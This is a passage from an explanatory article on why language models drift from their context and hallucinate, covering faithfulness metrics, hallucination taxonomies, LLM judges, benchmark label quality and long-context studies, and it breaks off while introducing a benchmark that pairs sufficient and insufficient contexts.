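# Why language models drift from their context and hallucinate, and which remedies strengthen their use of it

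## What does it mean for a language model to depend on its context?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Chatbots and translation systems run on large language models, and every answer they give continues some earlier text, called the context. The context includes whatever a person or another program has supplied, such as a question or a document, and whatever the model has already written in reply. Language models have two long-standing faults in how their output relates to the context. They can drift, so that a story contradicts its own opening, or they can hallucinate, which means producing content that is false or that their source does not support. Researchers have proposed several causes for these faults and a long list of remedies, many of which try to make the output depend more on the context.

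### From context to next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-word prediction with the prompt "So long and thanks for". In its example, the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write a text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", that word joins the context, and the model predicts again from six words instead of five, now giving "the" a probability of 0.77. Repeating this step produces a text of any length, and every prediction after the first depends on the model's own earlier output as well as on the prompt. Actual models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary.

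The standard design for such models is the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) explains that attention is causal in models that write from left to right, which means a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The vector for "for" can therefore take in information from "thanks" and "long", but the vector for "long" can't take in anything to its right.

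After the last layer, the vector at the final position is the hidden state, which *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) describes as a summary of the context up to that step. The output layer is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden state by a row gives that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

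$$P(w \mid c_t) = \frac{\exp(h_t^\top e_w)}{\sum_{v} \exp(h_t^\top e_v)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the context at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $e_w$ is the output layer's row for token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential turns differences between scores into ratios between probabilities. For example, "All" at 0.44 is 4/3 as probable as "the" at 0.33, so its score is about 0.29 higher. The rows of the output layer are the same for every prompt, so the context can change the prediction only by changing the hidden state. Some researchers argue that the hidden state has too few dimensions to produce the right prediction for every context, a problem they call the softmax bottleneck.

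In many summarization and translation systems, an encoder network processes the source and a decoder network writes the output, using cross-attention to draw on the encoder's vectors at every step. The original transformer had this form. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists GPT and Claude among the decoder-only models, which process the source and their own output as one continuous text.

### Open-ended and conditional generation

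How closely an output should follow its context depends on the task. In open-ended generation, such as story writing, the prompt allows many good continuations. In conditional generation, the text must follow from a given source, such as an article to summarize, a text to translate or a table to describe. (Jurafsky and Martin use "conditional generation" more broadly, for anything a model writes in response to a prompt.) Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that open-ended generation requires a model to make things up. An invented event is acceptable in a fantasy story but is an error in the summary of an earnings report.

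The typical fault in open-ended generation is drift, meaning output that is incoherent with the prompt or with the model's own earlier text, such as a story in which a character dies in the second paragraph and is alive in the fifth. The typical fault in conditional generation is hallucination. Outputs there are usually short, which leaves less room for drift, as *HistAlign* (Wan, Zhang and Bansal, 2023) observes. The two faults overlap, and the terms are not used consistently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes unfaithful output as output that "drifts" from the input. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts self-contradiction as a kind of hallucination. In its example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8, then contradicts its own step by concluding that x = 3.

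### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

Output is faithful if the given context supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Usually it is both or neither. But suppose a museum leaflet dates the first Moon landing to 1968, and a model asked to summarize the leaflet writes 1969. The summary is factual, because the landing took place in 1969, but it is unfaithful, and it would misinform anyone who relies on it to learn what is in the leaflet, perhaps in order to correct the leaflet. A summary that repeated 1968 would be faithful but false. The model could meet both standards by giving the leaflet's date and noting the mistake.

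*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes faithfulness to the source from factuality, though it notes that some earlier work treated them as the same by taking the source as the standard of fact. It divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. In its example, an article says that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article doesn't mention those trials.

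Extrinsic content can be true. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the BBC's own summary sentence and one model's output both correctly give it as 2016.

Other papers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors differently. Maynez and colleagues classify errors by where the material came from, and call an error intrinsic if the model assembled it from terms in the source. They label "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" intrinsic because both the name and the office occur in the article, although the article leaves open whether Khan ever held the office. The same phrase would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' test. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead applies "extrinsic" to output with no grounding in the model's training data, such as a wrong answer to a question that Wikipedia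 covers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines both ideas in one definition. Two papers can therefore report rates of "extrinsic hallucination" that measure largely different errors.

Huang and colleagues replaced the older pair for general-purpose models, reasoning that people often ask such models questions without supplying a source. They distinguish factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations, and they divide the latter into departures from the user's instruction, departures from the supplied context, and the logical inconsistency of the equation above. For example, a model departs from the user's instruction if it answers a question it was asked to translate. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reviews these schemes and concludes that the field still lacks an objectively measurable definition. This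 matters in practice because the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) stresses.

### A proposal for a single definition

In December 2025 Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, tried to fold the competing definitions into one. Anyone who wants to count hallucinations must first specify three things. The reference world W is whatever counts as true for the task, which may be one document, an encyclopedia or the current state of a web page. The view V is the part of that world available to the model for a given input x. The conflict policy P settles which source wins when sources disagree. Together these fix a truth function that labels each claim in the output true, false or unknown. An output y, with its set of claims C(y), hallucinates exactly when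 at least one claim comes out false:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Under this definition, if the policy makes the museum leaflet the authority, the summary that gives 1969 contains a hallucination, and if the authority is real-world fact, the summary that gives 1968 does.

Under this definition, much of what Ji and colleagues call extrinsic error would not count as hallucination when the source document is the only authority, because the claims are unknown rather than false. One of the worked examples concerns Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film. A document supplied to the model explains that Freedonia is fictional and has no capital, but the model names a capital and gives a population of two million. The definition counts the capital as a hallucination because it is false, but not the population, which is merely unknown.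 Liu and colleagues concede that unknown claims may need separate rules.

Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors about the state of the world. A software agent that reports clicking a "Submit" button that does not exist has hallucinated, whereas one that reads the page correctly and chooses the wrong button has planned badly. Some researchers instead treat hallucination mainly as a problem of calibration, in which models answer when they ought to admit uncertainty. Liu and colleagues reply that an agent with no record of the right button might admit its uncertainty and would still fail at its task. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it also partly supports the calibration view, because the agent that abstains has stopped hallucinating. Open questions are harder for the scheme because they have no complete reference world, and people may disagree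 about which source should take precedence. The scheme can still force whoever publishes a hallucination rate to state the assumptions behind it.

### The early counts

The figures that first drew attention to the problem came from summarization, and they show how much those assumptions matter. In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) believed they were the first to study faithfulness in abstractive summarization, where a system composes new sentences instead of selecting existing ones. They trained a recurrent neural network, a design older than the transformer, to compress the opening sentence of a news story into a headline. They checked 100 of its outputs by hand and judged 68 faithful, 27 fake and 5 too incomplete to assess. The paper rounds the share of fakes to "nearly 30%". In one case, the source sentence reported a delay in the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims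 after the UN refugee agency withdrew from a joint scheme to return refugees. The generated headline described the Muslims as postponed and the agency as pulling out of Bosnia. Cao and colleagues found that the network tended to treat the words nearest a verb as the verb's subject and object.

Maynez and colleagues ran a larger study on XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. They sampled 500 articles and collected summaries from four systems and the BBC's journalists. Three trained annotators marked every span that the article did not support. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three marked at least one of the same words.

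| Who or what wrote the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network able to copy source words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that the journalists hallucinated about as often as the machines by this standard. This is because the dataset's "summaries" are the introductory sentences of the articles, which often contain facts that appear nowhere else in the text. Systems trained on these pairs learned to add information without the knowledge needed to get it right, and over 90% of their extrinsic additions were false. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions to be true and did not check them. Intrinsic errors, which they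 define as misused material from the article, were more than twice as common in the machine summaries as in the human ones.

The rise from 30% to more than 70% doesn't show that systems got worse, because the two studies measured different things. Cao and colleagues looked for misstated facts in compressed single sentences, whereas Maynez and colleagues counted any unsupported span, true or false, on a dataset that rewards going beyond the article. *FEQA* (2020) found that faithfulness depended on the dataset even within a single study. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay close to the article's wording, were significantly more faithful than models trained on XSum, and two of the XSum models made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. All these systems are old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

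### Weak context dependency as a common cause

Context dependency is the degree to which a model's output changes appropriately when its context changes. Adding "all" to "So long and thanks for" raised the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.77, a large and sensible change. The museum leaflet can be used to test for this dependency by changing its date from 1968 to 1971. A model that depends on the leaflet then writes 1971, while a model that writes 1969 regardless is drawing on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it stored in its weights during training. When the leaflet gives the correct date, 1969, both models write it, so a faithful summary is not by itself evidence that the model used the source. Sensitivity to context is not enough either, because the output can depend on the wrong part of the context, as when changing the museum's opening hours changes the date in the summary.

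Wan and colleagues attribute both the incoherence of machine-written stories and the unfaithfulness of machine-written summaries to models making too little use of their context. The idea is attractive because a story so far and an article to summarize both affect the next token through the same attention layers and hidden state. If they are right, a change that strengthens the use of context should make stories more coherent and summaries more faithful, so they tried one training method on both kinds of task.

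The early studies give the hypothesis mixed support. Extrinsic errors fit it well. Maynez and colleagues suggest that a decoder with too little information from the source behaves like an open-ended language model and fills the gap with plausible text. The Bosnian headline fits less easily, since nearly all its words came from the source but the network got the relation between them wrong. To explain both, "weak use" of context has to include misreading it as well as neglecting it.

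A rival explanation is that models learn to hallucinate from their training data. Ji and colleagues identify mismatches between sources and reference texts as the main way data cause hallucination, and a model that imitated the XSum journalists perfectly would add unsupported facts however well it processed the article. Both explanations can be true, because training on such pairs may teach a model to neglect its source. But they differ for stories, because a story has no source document for its reference text to diverge from. Cleaner pairs of articles and summaries should therefore reduce hallucination in summaries but leave drift in stories about the same.

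## How can use of the context and faithfulness to it be measured?

Researchers test whether a model depends on its context by changing the context and seeing whether the output changes, as with the date in the museum leaflet. They test faithfulness separately, by comparing the output with its source.

### Did the context change the prediction?

The crudest method is to cut the context short, shuffle it or replace it with unrelated text, and see how much worse the model does. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (2024) tested systems that translate a sentence with either the correct surrounding text or random tokens as context. A system counted as using its context only if the two gave different results. The random tokens are a control, because extra text can improve a translation system for reasons unrelated to its content. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021),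 in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, cite evidence that most such improvements had no clear interpretation, and that some came from the extra text acting as useful noise. A large drop in performance isn't conclusive either, since scrambled text may simply confuse a model.

Comparing probabilities gives a finer measure. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between an output $y$ and a context $c$, given the rest of the input $x$, is

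$$\mathrm{PMI}(y; c \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

Suppose someone asks a model for the year of the first Moon landing. Without the museum leaflet, the model gives "1969" a probability of 0.90 and "1968" a probability of 0.02. With the leaflet, which gives the year as 1968, the probabilities become 0.35 and 0.60. The PMI of "1968" is log 0.60 − log 0.02 in natural logarithms, or about 3.4, which means the leaflet made that answer 30 times as probable. The PMI of "1969" is about −0.9, because the leaflet made it less probable. A word whose probability the leaflet doesn't change has a PMI of zero.

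Subtracting the second term removes a bias in plain probability. As *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) points out, a model may give a summary a high probability because it is plausible in itself, even if it has little to do with the document.

Fernandes and colleagues averaged the same difference over a whole test set of translations and named the result conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI):

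$$\mathrm{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log q(y_i \mid x_i, C_i) - \log q(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the sentence to translate, $C_i$ is the surrounding text, $q$ is the model's probability and $y_i$ is a human translation. A positive value therefore means the context moved the model towards a good answer, and a negative value means it moved the model away from one. Fernandes and colleagues trained a single model to work both with and without context, so that no other difference could affect the result. Values from different models are harder to compare, and *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* relies mainly on whether CXMI is positive or negative.

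To check CXMI, Fernandes and colleagues used sentences that a system can translate correctly only with context. For example, "It always welcomes the misguided lamb" needs "sie" in German if "it" is a church, because the German word for church is feminine. They compared each sentence's score with whether the context had corrected the model's choice. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French, so CXMI only partly captures this kind of context use. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) later extended CXMI from whole test sets to single sentences and words.

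Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to know how much private information a response gives away about a document. Their measure, context influence, removes a passage $D_i$ from the context $D$ and adds up the absolute changes in the log-probability of each token $y_t$ that the model wrote:

$$\tau = \sum_t \Big|\log p(y_t \mid D, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid D \setminus D_i, x, y_{<t})\Big|$$

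The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the response up to that point. If the passage is the whole context, each term is the absolute value of a token's PMI.

One of their experiments shows the advantage of context influence over counting copied words. GPT-Neo was trained on abstracts from PubMed, a medical database, while the similar model OPT was not. When the two answered questions about such abstracts, 268 of GPT-Neo's 1,000 responses closely matched the abstract's wording, compared with 251 of OPT's. By that count, GPT-Neo relied on the context slightly more. Context influence gave the opposite order, with 45.7 for OPT and 38.8 for GPT-Neo. This is more plausible, because GPT-Neo could partly reproduce what it had already stored.

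Taking the absolute value makes it impossible to tell whether the context helped. Influence can also rise without any gain in faithfulness. When Flemings and colleagues amplified the effect of the context on Llama 3 8B Instruct (context-aware decoding), the context's influence on news summaries rose from 92 to 134, but an automatic faithfulness score stayed at 98 out of 100. That score had little room to rise, and on medical questions it rose from 57 to 63.

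All the probability measures require access to a model's token probabilities, which the developers of closed models often restrict. When they do, researchers mostly have to judge the finished text.

### Does the output fit its source?

ROUGE, the traditional score for summaries, counts the words a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Both scores work badly when the references themselves contain hallucinations, as most of the BBC summaries in XSum do. A faithful system leaves out details that aren't in the article, so it loses points whenever the reference includes them. On XSum, for example, Wan and colleagues' training method lowered ROUGE-L from 36.4 to 35.5 but raised the share of summaries that human raters judged faithful from 19% to 26%. The raters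 found no significant difference in how informative the summaries were.

Entity precision is the percentage of names and other entities in a summary that also occur in the source document, so it needs no reference summary. It detects invented people and places, but it would give a perfect score to "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", since the article contains both the name and the office. It also penalizes true entities that the source doesn't mention. To address this problem, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) classifies entities missing from the source as factual or non-factual.

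Entailment metrics can catch wrong relations as well as wrong names. A document entails a claim if anyone who accepts the document has to accept the claim. The FactCC metric, introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), is a classifier trained on examples that a program generates from a document's sentences. The program labels a sentence consistent if it is unchanged or only reworded, for instance by translating it into another language and back. To make inconsistent examples, it negates the sentence or swaps a name, number or pronoun. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports a weighted accuracy of about 73% for FactCC and notes that it fails on summaries that depart far from the source's wording.

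Dependency arc entailment (DAE), from *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), checks the grammatical links within a sentence. A parser links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb, and a model predicts whether the source entails each link. In the headline that described Bosnian Muslims as postponed, DAE should reject the link between "Muslims" and "postponed" even though the source was about both the Muslims and a delay. The original method combined the predictions into a score for the sentence. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) uses a stricter version, which labels a summary non-factual if the source fails to entail any one of its links.

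Newer detectors have the same basic design but better training data. MiniCheck, for example, was trained on hallucinated examples that GPT-4 wrote. The other main approach is to give a large language model the source and the output and ask it to find unsupported claims. Some detectors use the generating model's internal states instead of its text.

### Credit for copying

A summary that copies whole sentences is usually faithful, so a metric can look accurate by rewarding copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested this in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, using summaries from 16 systems. Scores from the metric FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgments of faithfulness and 0.59 with the average length of the copied passages. For another metric, DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Copied length alone picked the more faithful of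 two systems 81% of the time, about as often as DAE. But among systems that were faithful without much copying, FactCC, DAE and copied length each chose correctly in only about 40% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

Copying makes summaries more faithful, so a method can raise its faithfulness score just by copying more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained versions of one summarizer on headlines that copied from their articles to different degrees. The version that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and human raters gave it a faithfulness score of 72%. The version that copied most took 87% of its words from the source and scored 89%. They therefore compare each new method with a baseline that copies as much as it does. Two published methods for improving faithfulness failed to beat that baseline consistently, which suggests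 that much of their apparent gain came from copying.

Other superficial changes affect the scores. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added empty but harmless sentences to summaries and found that the scores from several trained metrics rose. The rise was often larger than the difference in scores between a weaker summarizer and a more factual one. Some metrics' scores also changed more after harmless rewording than after real errors were corrected. Trained metrics can also transfer poorly to new subjects. When *Real-World Summarization* (2025) tested metrics on short hotel descriptions, simple word overlap outperformed most of the trained ones.

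### Language models as judges

In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, a prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, was the most robust evaluator, but its parametric knowledge influenced its judgements. They gave it documents altered to contain falsehoods, each with one summary that matched the document and one that was true but unsupported. It preferred the unsupported summary in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. This bias is small, but it favours unsupported content, which a faithfulness test should catch.

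*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors and judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. The best judge, GPT-4o, averaged 77%. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck reached 74%, and HHEM, a much smaller detector from the company Vectara, where several of the researchers worked, reached 66%. All of them did worst on *FaithBench* (2024), which was built from articles whose summaries earlier detectors had disagreed about.

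Tamber and colleagues then gave the judge nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the errors. This raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on *FaithBench* to 84%, from at most 69%. The method suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but it can't help with a new document that has no annotated summaries.

More recent judges agree with people fairly well, though unevenly. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models write sentences from lists of facts in four languages, then compared ratings from five judge settings with human ratings of faithfulness. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 if the ratings are identical.

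| Judge | 540 texts used to tune the prompt | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The choice of judge changed the study's answer to whether models are less faithful to facts they have reason to disbelieve. On a five-point scale, Kimi K3 scored sentences written from false facts 0.05 points lower than sentences written from true ones. DeepSeek put the gap at 0.18 for the same sentences. Even Kimi's figure is doubtful. It scored sentences from true facts 0.35 points higher than human raters did, but those from false facts only 0.16 points higher, and the difference between these errors is about four times the gap it reported. A judge that agrees well with human raters overall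 can therefore still create a false difference between two conditions.

In another recent case, two judges gave very different hallucination rates for the same summaries. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check 1,000 summaries written by a small model. GPT-5.2 flagged hallucinations in none of them and Claude in 25.5%. Five annotators then examined 100 summaries on which the judges disagreed, and sided with Claude in 84% of cases. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the report names the judge and shows how its judgments compare with people's on similar text.

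### How reliable are the human labels?

Agreement with human labels is a good standard only if the annotators apply the intended definition. Most benchmarks define a summary as unfaithful if any sentence lacks support, but record a single human label for the whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that annotators forgive an isolated error. They had five language models judge every sentence in four benchmarks, then compared each summary's human label with its worst sentence score and its average sentence score. The average matched the human labels better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

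They also manually checked the 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labelled faithful, and found real errors in 61 of them. An evaluator can therefore improve its agreement with such labels by becoming more lenient.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by reviewing disputed labels. When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the benchmark's label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on another. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they read the models' explanations before deciding, which probably raised those percentages.

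Labels can also measure the wrong property. Many question-answering benchmarks are meant to test factuality, but their automatic labels mark an answer as a hallucination if it goes beyond a short reference answer. If the reference is "1969", for example, "July 1969" may be marked as a hallucination even though the month is correct. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human factuality labels for 900 answers. Automatic labels agreed with the human labels much less than two human annotators agreed with each other. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the judge was prompted to assess factual correctness instead of support from the reference.

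### Stories and other open-ended text

A story has no source document to check it against, so researchers combine several indirect scores. One is n-gram diversity, the share of word sequences in a text that are distinct, usually combined across sequences of several lengths. "The cat sat and the cat slept" contains six pairs of neighbouring words, and "the cat" occurs twice, so five of the six pairs are distinct, a diversity of 0.83. Text from a model stuck in a loop scores close to zero, but high diversity doesn't show that a text makes sense, because a list of random words scores close to one.

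Another score, MAUVE, compares a large collection of machine-written texts with a collection of human-written ones. A language model turns each text into a vector, and an algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters. MAUVE then compares how the two collections are spread over the clusters. The score is close to 1 if the spreads match, and it falls if the machine writes kinds of text that people rarely write or rarely writes kinds that people often do. Since MAUVE scores whole collections, it can't identify an individual story that contradicts its own opening.

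Wan and colleagues approximate coherence more directly, by comparing the prompt with the continuation. They use SimCSE, a model that gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, and take the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector $a$ and the continuation's vector $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It can detect a continuation that moves to an unrelated subject, but a continuation that repeats the prompt gets a perfect score. Contradictions may score well too. If a story opens with "Maria buried her brother on Monday", the sentence "On Tuesday her brother came down to breakfast" shares its characters and time frame, and may well score higher than the consistent "The house was quiet, and his coat still hung in the hall." The measure also doesn't compare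 later parts of the continuation with one another, which is where much drift occurs.

Automatic scores for conversation can also reflect surface features, such as length, as much as quality. Durmus and colleagues examined USL-H, a metric that scores chatbot replies, on a set of conversations between people with assigned personas. Its scores correlated at 0.50 with human ratings and at 0.51 with reply length. For stories, Wan and colleagues used human raters as well as the cosine score to compare two training methods. Raters found the continuations from the higher-scoring method more coherent in 48% of pairs and less coherent in 20%. Their judgments matched the cosine score's ranking, but comparing only two methods is a limited test of the score.

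## How much of their context do models use?

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that these windows have grown from a few dozen tokens at most in early models to 4,000, 128,000, one million and even ten million. *War and Peace* fits in a million tokens. But a model may make little use of most of the text it receives.

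### Early findings

The first detailed studies altered distant parts of the context and measured the effect on prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues (2018) did this with recurrent networks in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. The networks made some use of about the last 200 tokens, but shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made little difference, so they seemed to retain only the rough topic of that text. Sun and colleagues (2021) similarly found that in transformers built for long texts, context more than 2,000 tokens back improved the prediction of only a small set of tokens, such as those the model could copy from it.

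The average effect would be small even for a model that used a whole novel perfectly, because most of the words are predictable from the last few sentences. Later tests therefore use questions that only one passage can answer. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues placed that passage at different points among irrelevant ones. Models answered best when the passage came first or last, and often missed it in the middle.

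### Finding a fact without matching words

Many tests of long contexts hide one sentence, called the needle, in a long irrelevant text and then ask about it. If the question repeats words from the needle, the model can find the sentence by matching them. The benchmark NoLiMa (2025) largely removes this shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model must know from training that the opera house is in Dresden.

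*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes results for two small models, with 7 and 4 billion parameters. The table compares their percentages of correct answers on NoLiMa and QA-1, a task whose questions usually share words with the passage that answers them.

| Test | Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
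| QA-1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| QA-1 | Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B both lost about 10 points on QA-1. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its accuracy and Qwen3-4B lost most of it. Length may not be the only reason, since both models already did badly on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens. Small models may also lack facts that the questions depend on, such as where the Semper Opera House is.

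Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation, though. The same paper introduces a method that adjusts how a model encodes token positions, depending on the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The method adds no facts, so the model presumably already had the knowledge it needed for many of the questions it had got wrong. Qwen3-4B gained much less at 32,000 tokens, from 4.0% to 8.3%.

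The content of the surrounding text matters as well as its length. In one experiment, *UNREAL* (2026) always kept the passage with the answer in the context and varied the passages around it. Irrelevant passages that a search step retrieved for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and the gap widened as more passages were added. This is a problem for systems that search a document collection before answering, because the irrelevant passages they retrieve tend to be of this kind. On another benchmark, LOFT, models did better with a selection of passages than with the full context, whatever the size of the selection.

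### Failing after finding the evidence

A model can also find the right passage and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) by making the evidence as easy to find as possible. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming and inserted irrelevant essays between the evidence and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

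When 1,000 problems from the exam collection MMLU were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of them perfectly, about as many as in the short versions, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24%. The model also did worse on a simple addition task, in which it had to add three of 50 variables whose values were listed. Its accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8%.

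Replacing the essays with blank spaces didn't remove the effect. One problem was to find x3, given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. The model correctly answered 146 when the prompt was short. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it worked out that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

Du and colleagues tested recitation separately, so a sceptic could object that a model may recite a passage on request but still overlook it when solving the problem. They address this objection well in another experiment, where they blocked the model's attention to all the irrelevant tokens, leaving it only the evidence and the question. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so distance between the evidence and the question can reduce accuracy even without distraction. But accuracy also dropped when the evidence came after the irrelevant text, immediately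 before the question, so distance can't be the only cause.

The effect was less consistent in the commercial models of the time. With 30,000 spaces inserted, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the arithmetic problems and 1 on MMLU, and still added up the variables perfectly. Gemini gained 6 points on the arithmetic problems. Claude 3.5 fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options and suggests that Claude often gave no usable answer rather than a wrong one.

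As a remedy, Du and colleagues have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt that contains this evidence and the question. This raised GPT-4o's score on the long-context benchmark RULER by up to 4%.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) favours the opposite diagnosis. Its test adapts NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to one million characters and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer, which helps separate failures to find evidence from failures to reason about it. The two papers needn't conflict, because the main obstacle probably depends on the task. Du and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find, whereas NoLiMa makes it hard.

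### The same question with and without the evidence

In the tests above, the context always contains the evidence the model needs. In practice it often doesn't, and a model that has to rely on its context should then decline to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark that tests models on the same question with and without that evidence in the context.

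Each item pairs a sufficient context with a nearly identical insufficient one. For example, one question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient context is a passage about private schooling that mentions that compulsory education began in Massachusetts in 1852. The insufficient context is the same passage without the state and the year. Earlier benchmarks usually tested the two conditions with different questions, so any difference in results could have come from the questions instead of the contexts.

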